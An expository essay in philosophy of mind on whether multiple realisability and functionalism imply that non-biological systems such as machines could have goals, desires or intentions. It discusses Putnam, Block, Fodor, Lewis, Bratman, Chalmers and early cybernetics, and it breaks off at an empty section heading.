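# Multiple realisability and whether non-biological systems can have goals

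## The argument from multiple realisability, and what it would show about goals

In the philosophy of mind, multiple realisability is the claim that one kind of mental state can occur in systems that differ physically. Memory is a common example. Humans remember using the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, while bees use very different structures called mushroom bodies. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, adds that implanted silicon chips might one day do the same work. If memory can occur in all of these, it is not the same thing as any one of them.

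Philosophers have mostly used multiple realisability in a dispute about reduction, over whether neuroscience or physics could replace psychological explanations. It also bears on whether something without a brain, or without any living tissue, could have goals. If a mental state can occur in different materials, and having a goal is a mental state, then it seems a machine could have a goal just as an animal can. Whether this reasoning holds depends on what a goal is and on what evidence supports each step.

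### Kinds, tokens and realisers

A mental kind is a sort of mental state, such as pain, hunger or the belief that it will rain. Philosophers distinguish the kind, or type, from its individual occurrences, which they call tokens. The string "1 1 2", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, contains three numeral tokens but only two numeral types. Likewise, two people who both want coffee have two tokens of one type of desire. The question of multiple realisability is whether tokens of a single mental type can belong to different physical types.

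A physical state realises a mental state when it makes up that mental state in a given system. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability*, according to a psychological theory, state S1 leads to state S2 with a probability of 0.73 in the presence of state S15. In one man's brain, state B5 leads to state B67 with the same probability, given the neural stimulus B4. The three brain states are related to one another in the same way as the three states in the theory, so his brain realises that part of the theory. B5 is the "core realiser" of S1. The "total realiser" is B5 together with the other brain states whose relations match the theory. Without those other states, B5 would not have the relations that make it S1.

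According to the identity theory, each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state. Smart, in *Sensations and brain processes*, one of the theory's founding papers, meant identity in the strict sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* makes clear, this means that an experience of pain is a brain process and does not merely accompany one. The usual comparison is with water and H2O. Gozzano and Hill, in *New Perspectives on Type Identity*, distinguish this identity of types from the weaker thesis that each individual pain is some individual brain event. Multiple realisability does not threaten the weaker thesis, which allows another creature's pain to be a physically different sort of event.

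Functionalists hold that a mental state's causes, effects and relations to other states make it the kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simple version of pain as a state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. On this account, anything in that state is in pain, whatever its body is made of. Functionalists treat desires the same way. Someone who wants coffee is disposed to order it when it is on offer, unless she has a stronger desire to avoid it.

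The computational theory of mind is a more specific view, on which thinking is computation over inner representations. Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, took those representations to be language-like symbols. A functionalist need not accept the computational theory, since a state can have a causal role without being a step in a computation. Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, suggest that the comparison with computers largely explains why so many philosophers find multiple realisability obvious. These philosophers reason that one program runs on many machines, so one mind should too. Polger and Shapiro are unconvinced, noting that digestion also turns inputs into outputs, and that this is a poor reason for regarding stomachs as computers.

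### Putnam's argument against the identity theory

Hilary Putnam argued in *The nature of mental states* (1975), a reprint of a 1967 paper, that an identity theorist would have to find a physical-chemical state such that any organism is in pain exactly when its brain is in that state. The brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs would all have to be capable of this state. Putnam included molluscs because octopuses are molluscs and "certainly feel pain". Any extraterrestrial that feels pain would have to be capable of the state too. No physically possible creature that cannot feel pain could be in it.

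Putnam allowed that evolution might conceivably have arrived at the same brain state for pain in every species that feels it, just as octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes out of different kinds of cells. But he thought this "an ambitious hypothesis", and he pointed out that identity theorists mean their theory to cover every psychological state, so a single counterexample would refute it. His candidate was hunger. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, but the physical state differs between them, the theory is false. He judged it "overwhelmingly probable" that such a case could be found. The choice of hunger matters for the question of goals because hunger directs behaviour towards an end, food, whereas pain is primarily a feeling.

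Philosophers usually write the argument as two premises and a conclusion, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

1. At least some mental kinds are multiply realisable by distinct physical kinds.
2. If a mental kind is multiply realisable by distinct physical kinds, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. So at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

The argument is valid, and its second premise rests on the logic of identity. If hunger is brain state P, then nothing could be hungry without being in P, just as nothing could have a mass of one kilogram without having a mass of about 2.2 pounds. A single possible case of hunger without P would refute the identity. Critics have mostly disputed the first premise, arguing that minds and brains correspond more closely than Putnam supposed when we classify both at the same level of detail.

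David Lewis offered another reply to Putnam. He proposed that identities hold within a domain, so that pain is one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, much as the winning lottery number is 03 this week and was 61 last week. This preserves a form of the identity theory while allowing that different creatures have different realisers. Someone who sides with Lewis against Putnam can therefore still accept that a machine might have goals, each identical to some state of the machine.

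A mental kind is multiply realised if it actually occurs with relevantly different realisers, and multiply realisable if it could. Philosophers offer hunger in octopuses and mammals as an actual case, and silicon androids and green-slimed Martians as possible ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a mental type M as multiply realisable if there is a metaphysically possible world in which tokens of type P realise M, and one in which tokens of a different type Q do. This is a weak requirement, since these worlds need not obey our laws of nature. It is enough to refute a strict identity, but it gives little support to claims about machines. The possibility of a hungry robot under different physics doesn't show that an engineer could build one under ours.

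### The argument for goals

Putnam's conclusion is negative. It rules out one account of what hunger is, and it does not place hunger in any machine. To get that far, an argument needs a positive account of goals, which functionalism supplies. Reconstructed in numbered steps, it runs:

1. A state is a goal because of the role it plays: what brings it about, how it guides behaviour, and how it interacts with the system's other states.
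2. That role does not require a brain or living tissue.
3. Some particular non-biological system has a state that plays the role.
4. So that system has a goal.

The argument works only if its first premise means that playing the role is enough for having a goal. If having a goal also requires something else, such as a certain past or a capacity to feel, then a machine could play the role perfectly and still have no goals.

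How plausible the second premise looks depends on how much the role includes. Polger and Shapiro compare two functional descriptions of pain. A computational description pairs inputs with outputs and leaves out nearly everything about the body. A teleological description explains pain by what natural selection favoured it for, and a detailed one can hardly avoid mentioning the organism's physical structure. Similarly, if hunger is described as a state that sets off a search for energy when reserves run low and ends once they are full, a robot vacuum cleaner returning to its charging dock may qualify. Only animals qualify if the description also includes falling blood sugar and an empty stomach.

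The first two premises together show only that a non-biological system *could* have goals. The claim that one *does* also requires the third premise, which we can establish only by examining a particular system and finding the state, not by reflecting on what goals are. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, early allies of Putnam, compared mental kinds with mousetraps, which also come in physically different forms. The comparison also illustrates why the third premise is needed, since a plastic cup isn't a mousetrap just because mousetraps can be made of plastic.

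A careless definition can also make the third premise too easy to satisfy. Putnam's theory treated minds as probabilistic automata, machines that move from state to state with fixed probabilities, and he admitted that everything is such an automaton under some description. If a suitable description were enough for an object to fill the role of a goal, stones would have goals, so the role has to be one that a system can fail to fill.

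### Two directions of inference

Putnam reasoned from multiple realisability to functionalism. He took different animals to share pain and hunger, argued that they were unlikely to share a brain state, and proposed a functional state of the whole organism as the better empirical hypothesis. In 1972, Block and Fodor also argued for functionalism, on the grounds that it is abstract enough to cover all the creatures that have a given mental kind, while theories that tie mental kinds to physical kinds are not. The argument for goals reverses this order by starting from functionalism and concluding that systems made of different materials, including machines, can have goals.

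Either inference may be sound on its own, but using both without independent evidence is circular. Goals are taken to be roles because they occur in physically different systems, and they are then taken to be possible in a machine because they are roles.

Polger and Shapiro doubt, in a note, that the reasons for functionalism are ever fully independent of multiple realisability. They also find a similar, smaller circularity in the work of Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation. Piccinini holds that computation is medium-independent, meaning that its inputs, outputs and mechanism can all consist of different materials, and in places he defines medium-independence in terms of multiple realisability. On that definition, anyone who infers that the mind is multiply realisable from the claim that it computes is assuming the conclusion. Piccinini has a second definition that avoids the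 circularity, but Polger and Shapiro argue that it no longer guarantees multiple realisability.

Putnam's evidence is less independent of his theory than it looks. He expected hunger and thirst to work in roughly similar ways across species, but conceded that this was "an artifact of the way in which we identify these states". Nobody would call an animal thirsty unless it seemed to seek drink and stopped once it had had enough. Putnam was therefore already using a rough functional test when he chose his examples, so it is not very surprising that they favoured a functional theory. The octopus still counts as evidence, because everyone, including identity theorists, uses behaviour to tell that an animal is hungry. But it cannot show on its own that hunger is nothing more than its functional role.

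To break the circle, one side needs support that does not come from the other, and functionalism has some. Behaviourists tried to define each mental state by the behaviour it produces, but the attempt failed because the behaviour also depends on the creature's other mental states. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gene believes that it will rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. This is a reason to define mental states partly by their relations to one another, and it does not depend on claims about octopuses or machines. It does not show, however, that these relations are all that matters.

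The comparative study of nervous systems provides independent support for multiple realisation, but only across different kinds of nervous system. Bees, octopuses and mammals are all living, evolved animals with nerve cells. Finding hunger in each of them would show that it does not need one particular kind of brain, but a sceptic could accept this and still insist that it needs a nervous system of some kind. Putnam asked in passing whether pain requires a brain at all, but the alternative he suggested, "perhaps some ganglia", was also nervous tissue. Extending the claim to systems without a nervous system requires either functionalism or direct evidence about machines. According to Polger, Block and Fodor included the likelihood of artificial intelligence among the grounds for multiple realisability. Anyone who does so cannot then offer multiple realisability as a reason to expect mental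 states in artificial systems.

### From function to intention

The word "goal" has several meanings in ordinary speech, and the argument works better for some than for others. The examples of a thermostat, a bacterium, a dog and a person planning a trip help to distinguish these meanings.

A function is what a thing is for. A thermostat is for keeping a room at a certain temperature and a heart is for pumping blood, but neither fact implies that the thing wants anything. A broken thermostat still has its function, which is why we can call it broken.

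Goal-directedness is a pattern of behaviour in which a system keeps reaching some end from varied starting points and after disturbance. A thermostat shows it to a modest degree. If someone opens a window, the heating comes on until the room is warm again. A bacterium that swims towards sugar shows it too, since it tends to move up the concentration gradient wherever in the dish it starts. The two differ in where the end comes from. The thermostat's target of twenty degrees is a derived goal, meaning one that a thing has only because a maker or user gave it, whereas nobody chose sugar as the bacterium's goal.

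A goal, or desire, is a state of the system that sets an end and guides behaviour towards it. A dog that wants the food in a kitchen cupboard scratches at the door, and when that fails it goes to find its owner. If it smells something better in the garden, it leaves. The same desire produces different movements as the dog's perceptions, memories and other desires change, and functionalists have this sort of interaction in mind. Philosophers disagree about whether the thermostat's setting or the bacterium's chemistry is a goal in this sense or only part of a mechanism that produces the pattern.

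Intending to do something requires more than wanting to do it. A woman may want to spend August in Norway and also want to spend it at home, and there is nothing wrong with that. Once she intends to go to Norway, she treats the matter as settled. She books leave, compares ferries and turns down a wedding invitation for the same week, without reopening the question. Her intention is a commitment that shapes the rest of her planning. It is much less clear that the dog has anything of this kind.

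It is easy to establish that some non-biological system fills the role of goal-directedness, since a thermostat does. Whether any fills the role of desire is open to dispute, and the role of intention is more demanding still, because the system would need plans and some way of holding to them. Evidence that a machine is goal-directed therefore does not show that it wants anything, let alone that it is committed to a plan as the traveller is.

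Philosophers who disagree about what a goal requires also disagree about the premises of the argument. Functionalists accept that filling the right role is enough for a state to be a goal, and that no particular material is needed to fill it. Daniel Dennett and his followers look to patterns in behaviour, and credit a system with goals when treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is a good way to predict what it will do. On historical views, a state aims at something only because of how it came about, for instance through natural selection or learning, so two systems with identical workings could differ in whether they have goals. Others hold that goals require a living body, a brain or a capacity to feel, and deny either that a machine could fill the role or that filling it would be enough.

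## The functionalist case that goals do not depend on biology

Functionalism requires more of a system than behaviourism did, because it defines a desire partly by its relations to other mental states. As Ned Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), two systems could respond identically to every input while only one has a given desire, because only that one has inner states related in the right way. A functionalist who says a machine has a goal is therefore making a claim about how its inner states are connected, and that claim need not mention cells, hormones or neurons. Functionalists disagree about how to describe these connections, and which machines count as having goals depends on the description.

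### Desires as states in a machine table

Putnam's version uses the probabilistic automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and a machine table. For each combination of state and sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and each motor output. Putnam proposed that a creature can feel pain if its states are related as the right kind of table specifies. The table does not specify what the states are made of. He remarked that even a body together with a soul, if there are souls, could be a probabilistic automaton.

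Putnam's example was pain, but his theory relies on something very like goals. He thought an organism that feels pain would need something resembling a "preference function", which ranks outcomes as better or worse, and some ability to learn from experience. On his account, pain involves signals, normally from sensors that detect damage, that rank very low on this function, so nothing can be in pain unless it prefers some outcomes to others.

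Block illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It has two states, S1 and S2, and accepts two coins:

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Releases nothing and goes to S2 | Releases a Coke and goes to S1 |
| Dime (10 cents) | Releases a Coke and stays in S1 | Releases a Coke and a nickel, and goes to S1 |

Suppose the machine is in S1 and a customer inserts a nickel. Nothing comes out, but the machine moves to S2, which in effect records the five cents. A second nickel releases the drink and returns the machine to S1. If the customer inserts a dime instead of the second nickel, the machine also gives her a nickel in change. The same coin has different effects depending on the machine's inner state.

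Block suggests thinking of S1 as "dime-desire" and S2 as "nickel-desire", though he adds that no functionalist would say a Coke machine desires anything. Functionalists claim that a real desire is a state of the same general sort in a much more complex table.

The table specifies the inputs and outputs physically, so any machine that fits it must take nickels and dimes and dispense nickels and Cokes. It also specifies how S1 and S2 lead to each other and to the outputs, but not what they are. S2 could be a raised lever, an electric charge or a chalk mark made by a clerk inside the cabinet. The inner states are multiply realisable, but the machine as a whole is not medium-independent, since it has to handle real coins and cans.

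Anyone writing a table for a desire must make a similar choice about inputs and outputs. If the outputs are muscle contractions, only something with muscles can have the desire, but if they are changes in the positions of objects, a robot could have it.

Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, accepted Putnam's case against the identity theory but denied that mental states are machine-table states. Several of their arguments apply to desires. An automaton is in only one state of its table at a time, whereas a person can want lunch, a pay rise and some quiet at once, and these desires jointly affect what she does. A machine table also has only finitely many states. Apart from the limits of memory and lifespan, there seems to be no end to what a person could want, since any new sentence describing a situation also describes a possible desire.

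Block and Fodor suggested that mental states might instead correspond to what they called computational states, which include any state that we can describe in terms of the machine's inputs, outputs and table states, such as having just printed a certain symbol. This class is much broader, and it still does not restrict what the machine is made of. Block and Fodor objected to the particular abstract description Putnam had chosen, but they did not propose adding any biology to it.

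One of Block and Fodor's objections threatens functionalism more generally. A state could perhaps have all the causes and effects of pain without feeling like anything, and they found it unacceptable to call such a state pain. The objection applies to goals only if wanting something also has to feel a certain way.

### Defining desire by its place in a theory

The functionalist account of desire appears circular, because it explains desires partly by how they interact with beliefs, and beliefs partly by how they interact with desires. David Lewis found a way to define all the mental terms at once. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he imagines a detective who tells the story of a crime, calling the culprits X, Y and Z. The story would explain just as much if it began, "There exist X, Y and Z such that...". If we later learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock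 and Mustard, we know who the culprits are.

Lewis treats psychology in the same way. Here is a very small theory of wanting water:

- Going without water causes a desire for water.
- Seeing a full glass causes a belief that there is water within reach.
- The desire and the belief together cause reaching for the glass.
- Drinking ends the desire.

To turn this into a definition, we replace the two mental terms with variables. Then *x* wants water if and only if there are two states, P and Q, such that going without water causes P, seeing a full glass causes Q, P and Q together cause reaching for the glass, drinking ends P, and *x* is in P. This definition avoids the circularity because it no longer uses the words "desire" and "belief".

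Block gives the general form. Let T be a psychological theory with mental terms S₁ to Sₙ, inputs I and outputs O. Then the definition of the first mental state is:

*x* is in S₁ ⇔ ∃F₁…∃Fₙ [T(F₁…Fₙ; I; O) and *x* has F₁]

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The method, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, works for any theory that relates mental states to inputs, outputs and one another. It does not require the states F₁ to Fₙ to be biological.

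Under a theory as small as the one about water, far too many systems would count as having mental states. Block describes a machine with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a recording of "ouch". It could easily have two states that satisfy a similarly small theory of pain, but it would feel nothing. An engineer could also build a mechanical arm that meets the definition of wanting water.

The natural way to exclude simple devices is to add conditions to the theory. A person who wants water, for example, will usually look for another glass if the first one breaks. She won't drink if she believes the water is poisoned, and she may go without if she wants something else more. Requiring each of these abilities excludes more simple devices because they lack the right organisation. A device could still meet all of these conditions without containing any living tissue.

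Lewis describes himself in *Reduction of Mind* as "a realist and a reductive materialist" about the mind. He combined this method with his form of the identity theory, in which the desire is whatever state occupies the role. Others identify the desire with the more abstract state of having something that occupies the role.

### Common sense or scientific psychology

The definition also depends on which theory supplies the roles. Lewis used common-sense psychology, the everyday knowledge with which people explain one another's behaviour. Putnam and Fodor expected the roles to come from scientific psychology, an approach Block calls "psychofunctionalism".

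The choice affects which machines can have goals. Common-sense psychology describes inputs and outputs that anyone can observe, such as nearby objects and body movements. Most people know that someone who wants a thing tends to pursue it, but they know little about the mechanism. A robot could satisfy such a theory even if its internal workings were very different from a human's.

A scientific theory might include much more in the role that defines desire. Psychologists might discover, for example, that human desires weaken with delay along a particular mathematical curve, or that they compete for a limited store of attention. If the role included these features, a machine that planned well but lacked them would not have desires. Block notes that psychofunctionalists can even specify inputs and outputs as signals in neurons, in which case only systems with neurons would qualify.

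Block regards this as a dilemma. A theory with little detail is too liberal, since it attributes mental states to things that lack them. Adding detail makes it chauvinistic, his term for a theory that denies mental states to things that have them.

Block illustrates the first problem with a robot that looks like a human but has a group of little men in its head. A card on the wall shows the current state of the machine table. When the card reads "G" and a certain light goes on, one of the men presses a button and changes the card to "M". The men carry out a machine table that describes you, so the robot behaves as you would. Block finds it implausible that the robot has a mind, even though it has the functional organisation that machine functionalism requires.

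The example is more persuasive about feeling than about goals. It is hard to believe that the robot has a toothache, but less strange to say that it is trying to catch a train, especially if it would find another route when the first was closed. Still, someone could insist that only the little men are trying to do anything.

A functionalist can try to avoid chauvinism by using only psychological laws that hold across many species. Putnam hoped for such laws and thought they were much more likely to exist than species-independent laws of neurophysiology. If the same principles of choice described people, crows and octopuses, features peculiar to human desire would not be part of desire's functional role. How detailed that role remained would depend on what comparative psychologists found.

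### Wanting as a relation to a representation

Fodor's computational theory describes in more detail what happens inside a system with goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, the theory pairs each attitude, such as believing or desiring, with its own psychological relation. A person desires that P if and only if she stands in the desire relation to a mental representation that means P.

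Suppose Anna wants the kettle to boil, and a minute later believes that it is boiling. On Fodor's view, she has a representation with much the same content in each case, but her mind uses it differently. In the desire, it guides her towards making the kettle boil, while in the belief it leads her to get out the cups. Some philosophers picture this as putting the same sentence in a "desire box" or a "belief box", where the boxes stand for different uses, not places in the brain.

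The theory answers two of the problems that Block and Fodor had raised for machine tables. A system can build endlessly many representations from a limited stock of parts, as a speaker builds sentences from words, so it can have endlessly many possible desires. It can also store and use several representations at once. Because representations have parts, the theory also helps to explain why wanting tea and cake is related to wanting tea.

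Computers were the obvious model, since they manipulate symbols according to their form, whatever the symbols are physically made of. If wanting something means using a representation in a certain way, then a computer could in principle want something. But suitable behaviour is not enough on Fodor's theory. A thermostat has a setting, but the setting doesn't combine with other representations to form new goals. A machine could also behave purposefully through many automatic responses, without storing any representation of its goal.

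The condition that the representation must *mean* P creates another difficulty. Block mentions Putnam's argument about a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone there could be functionally equivalent to you and still have no beliefs about water, because he has never had causal contact with it. By the same reasoning, he could not want water either.

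Block therefore limits functionalism to "narrow" mental states, those that depend only on what is inside the person. A functionalist can say that you and your twin have the same narrow desire and that your surroundings determine which liquid each of you wants. A machine's inner organisation would then give it the narrow desire, but its surroundings would help to determine what the desire was about.

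### Intention as a role in planning

The most detailed account of a role for goals concerns intention. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention has its own role in planning and is more than a strong desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it.

The woman who intends to spend August in Norway illustrates that role. If she still has the intention when August comes and believes it is time to leave, she will normally set out, whereas her desire to stay at home could have outweighed a mere desire to go.

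She does not readily reconsider her intention, but she would if her father fell ill. Bratman thought this stability was useful because people have limited time to deliberate. Someone who reconsidered every decision whenever new information arrived would rarely finish anything.

In the meantime, because of the intention, she has problems to solve, such as how to travel. Her plan can start out incomplete, but she has to fill in the necessary steps in time to carry it out. The intention also rules out incompatible options, which is why she turned down the wedding invitation.

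Bratman used these features to separate what people intend from what they merely expect. He imagined two bomber pilots. One bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill children in a nearby school. The other intends to kill the children to terrorise the enemy. Suppose each then considers a troop movement that would cause the school to be evacuated. The second pilot has reason to reject it because it conflicts with his plan. The first has no such reason, because he expects the children's deaths but his plan does not depend on them.

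None of these features is defined in terms of a nervous system. Bratman's reason for thinking that people need intentions also applies to other agents that have to act over time with limited powers of reasoning. In 1988, he worked with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack on a design for an artificial agent. The agent would screen out options incompatible with its existing plans, but could override the screening when something important came up.

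The design shows that one can describe much of the role precisely enough to program it. But a stored plan that a programmer has labelled an intention is one only if it guides further planning, remains stable in the right circumstances, and interacts with states that play the roles of belief and desire.

### What explanation by goals adds

Functionalists also argue that goals explain behaviour in a way that descriptions of the body cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which a man in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a telephone box and dials 9, then 1. He will almost certainly dial another 1 next, because he intends to call the emergency services and knows that their number is 911.

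A complete account of a man's nerves and muscles might explain how he moved his finger to dial the emergency number after an accident. But people learn the number in different ways, discover accidents by seeing them, hearing them or being told, and can dial with either hand. The neural events and movements differ from case to case and may have no useful physiological feature in common. Someone who looked only at physiology would miss the generalisation that people who intend to call for help, and know the number, tend to dial it.

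In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) made a similar argument about all the sciences other than basic physics. On the view he opposed, a psychological law reduces to physics only if "bridge laws" connect each of its kinds with a physical kind. Reducing the law that S₁ leads to S₂ therefore requires matching physical kinds P₁ and P₂, and a physical law that P₁ leads to P₂.

Fodor's main example was Gresham's law, the economic law that bad money drives out good. It is about monetary exchanges, which people can make with strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques. Every exchange is a physical event, but a physical description of all of them would be a long list joined by "or". Fodor denied that such a list picks out a physical kind. It is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat. He argued that these two laws do not imply a third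 connecting "sunlight on plants or friction" with "carbohydrates or heat".

Fodor proposed instead that each physical realiser of S₁ leads, by its own physical law, to some realiser of S₂. This preserves the psychological generalisation without requiring a single physical mechanism. It also explains why psychological laws have exceptions. If the man at the telephone faints after dialling 9 and 1, physiologists can explain why he didn't complete the call, and psychologists can keep their generalisation about people who intend to call for help.

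These arguments support treating intentions as real explanatory kinds, but they differ in how far they apply to machines. Pylyshyn's callers are all human, so his example shows at most that an intention can have different realisers in human nervous systems. Fodor went further and thought it increasingly likely that automata could satisfy psychological descriptions without satisfying neurological ones. That is an assumption, and anyone who doubts that machines could have goals will dispute it.

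Philosophers have also questioned whether multiple realisability blocks reduction. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, contends that one of the argument's premises supports a form of reductionism. The case for goals in machines can hold whether or not reduction succeeds. Even if physics could explain every emergency call separately, the callers would still share an intention, and a machine might share it too.

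### Whether a rock could have goals

Functionalists still have to show that stones lack the organisation that a goal requires. In 1988, Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism, published what he took to be a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. David Chalmers sets out the argument and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

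Take an automaton with two states, A and B. Its table says that A leads to B and B leads to A. Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Because its surroundings constantly affect it, the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Divide the seven minutes into intervals and call the range of physical states that the rock passes through in each interval s₁, s₂ and so on. We can then pair them with the states of the automaton:

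| Minute beginning | Rock's state | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A |

If we define physical state *a* as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and *b* as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆, the rock alternates between *a* and *b*, as the table requires. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. If having a mind just meant implementing the right such automaton, rocks would have minds, and presumably goals.

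Putnam's result for automata with inputs and outputs was weaker. He argued that any system with the right relations between inputs and outputs implements such an automaton. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, because the inner states would place no further condition on the system.

John Searle, better known for his Chinese room argument, made a similar claim in 1990. He held that under some interpretation the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, and concluded that whether something computes depends on how an observer describes it.

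Chalmers replies that implementation requires more than a matching sequence. If A leads to B in the table, the system must be one that *would* go into *b* whenever it was in *a*, even if other circumstances were different. The rock does not meet this condition, because it might have entered a physical state that the mapping does not cover if the sun had come out at 12:03. The system must also have the right dispositions for states that it never enters. If the table had a third state C that leads to A, some physical state of the rock would have to correspond to C and reliably lead to *a*, and Putnam's construction does not provide one.

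Chalmers then shows that this reply is not enough for the simplest automata. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the successive clock states can stand for A, B, A, B and so on. With the dial at 2, they can stand for C, A, B and so on. The system satisfies the conditional statements about all three states. Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind.

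Adding inputs helps but does not fully solve the problem. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs zero with one that checks whether each input is a prime number and then outputs zero. Their behaviour is identical, but only the second does any arithmetic. Yet if the first machine has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, there is a mapping on which it implements the second.

His solution is to describe minds with automata whose states have many components, perhaps thousands, which affect one another according to definite rules. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and those regions must influence one another in the corresponding way. A system could imitate this with a contrived mapping only if every component recorded the previous states of all the others, which no rock or wall comes close to doing. With three components,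 such a system would grow to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size in 100 steps.

Chalmers leaves some problems open. The impossibly large system still counts as an implementation under his definition, although he thinks it shouldn't. The requirement of separate regions may also be too strict, since an ordinary computer can move a stored value from one part of its memory to another. More importantly, explaining what it takes to implement an automaton does not show that implementing one is enough for a mind, and Chalmers calls showing this the harder half of the task.

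Others reject Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, on which any open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton during a limited period. If only the actual sequence matters, Chalmers's conditions are irrelevant. This is a serious worry about conscious experience, since it seems odd that what someone feels now could depend on a mechanism in her brain that is not being used.

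This is much less of a worry for goals, because a large part of what we mean by a goal is how something would behave if its circumstances changed. To say that a dog wants the food in the cupboard is partly to say what it would do if the door were locked or the food were moved. A film of the dog shows the same movements, but moving the food would not change them.

Chalmers accepts that one object can implement several automata at once, as a computer does when it runs two programs. If goals depend on implementation, the same machine might have different goals under each program, and we would have to say which program we meant.

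### Putnam's later argument about computational states

Putnam also used multiple realisability to argue against functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that mental states are "computationally plastic" as well as physically varied, meaning that the same belief can occur in systems in different computational states, just as it can occur in systems made of different materials.

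Block and Fodor had already found a version of this problem. Suppose you are most likely to say "damn" when you stub your toe, and someone else is most likely to say "darn". A machine table distinguishes states by their outputs and by the states that follow them, so the two of you are in different states. The difference spreads, because any state that leads to one of these states must also differ from its counterpart. If every state can eventually lead to every other, two automata that differ at all will have no states in common. But two people with different habits of speech can both want a cup of coffee.

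Putnam later argued against identifying a desire with one particular computational state, but his argument does not show that a machine cannot have the desire. If people with different programs can want the same thing, then a machine might want it without running any program that a human brain runs. The argument for goals in machines requires only that some kinds of organisation are sufficient for having a goal, and several different kinds could be.

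Lewis's method makes the relevant organisation harder to specify, because it allows two systems to share a desire even when their computations differ, provided that both satisfy the same broad theory. The theory has to be coarse enough that it doesn't matter whether someone says "damn" or "darn", but fine enough to distinguish someone who wants water from a mechanical arm that reaches for a glass. Common-sense psychology lets us draw such distinctions easily for people and familiar animals, but it developed without any need to draw them for machines.

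## The case that goals are patterns in behaviour

To tell whether a machine has a goal, a functionalist has to know how its inner states are connected. Other philosophers and scientists look at what the machine does. On their view, a system has a goal if it behaves as something with that goal would, and would keep doing so if circumstances changed. Machines can easily meet this condition. Defenders of the view have more trouble saying which systems don't have goals, and they disagree even about whether a falling rock has one.

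### Purpose as negative feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. They held that only some machines have purposes in this sense. A clockmaker has a purpose in making a clock, but the clock does not move towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but its owner can just as well fire it at random. They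 did, however, call a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful".

The torpedo steers by its error, the angle between its heading and the direction of the ship. If the ship lies to the left, the torpedo turns left, and it turns less sharply as the angle shrinks. If the ship changes course, the error reappears and the torpedo turns again. The feedback is negative because signals from the target restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room in much the same way.

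Feedback can also go wrong. If a light-seeking machine overshoots a moving lamp, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and eventually swings wildly. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar problem in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When these patients lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

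In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires predicting the paths of both the target and the stone. They found the same broad classes of behaviour in machines and organisms, and wrote that no qualitative difference between the two had yet appeared.

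They admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" was vague but did not think purpose was merely a matter of interpretation. When we lift a glass, they argued, we choose the purpose and the muscles follow. This argument does not carry over to the torpedo, which never chose anything. Feedback explains how the torpedo keeps to a goal that its makers gave it.

### Persistence and plasticity

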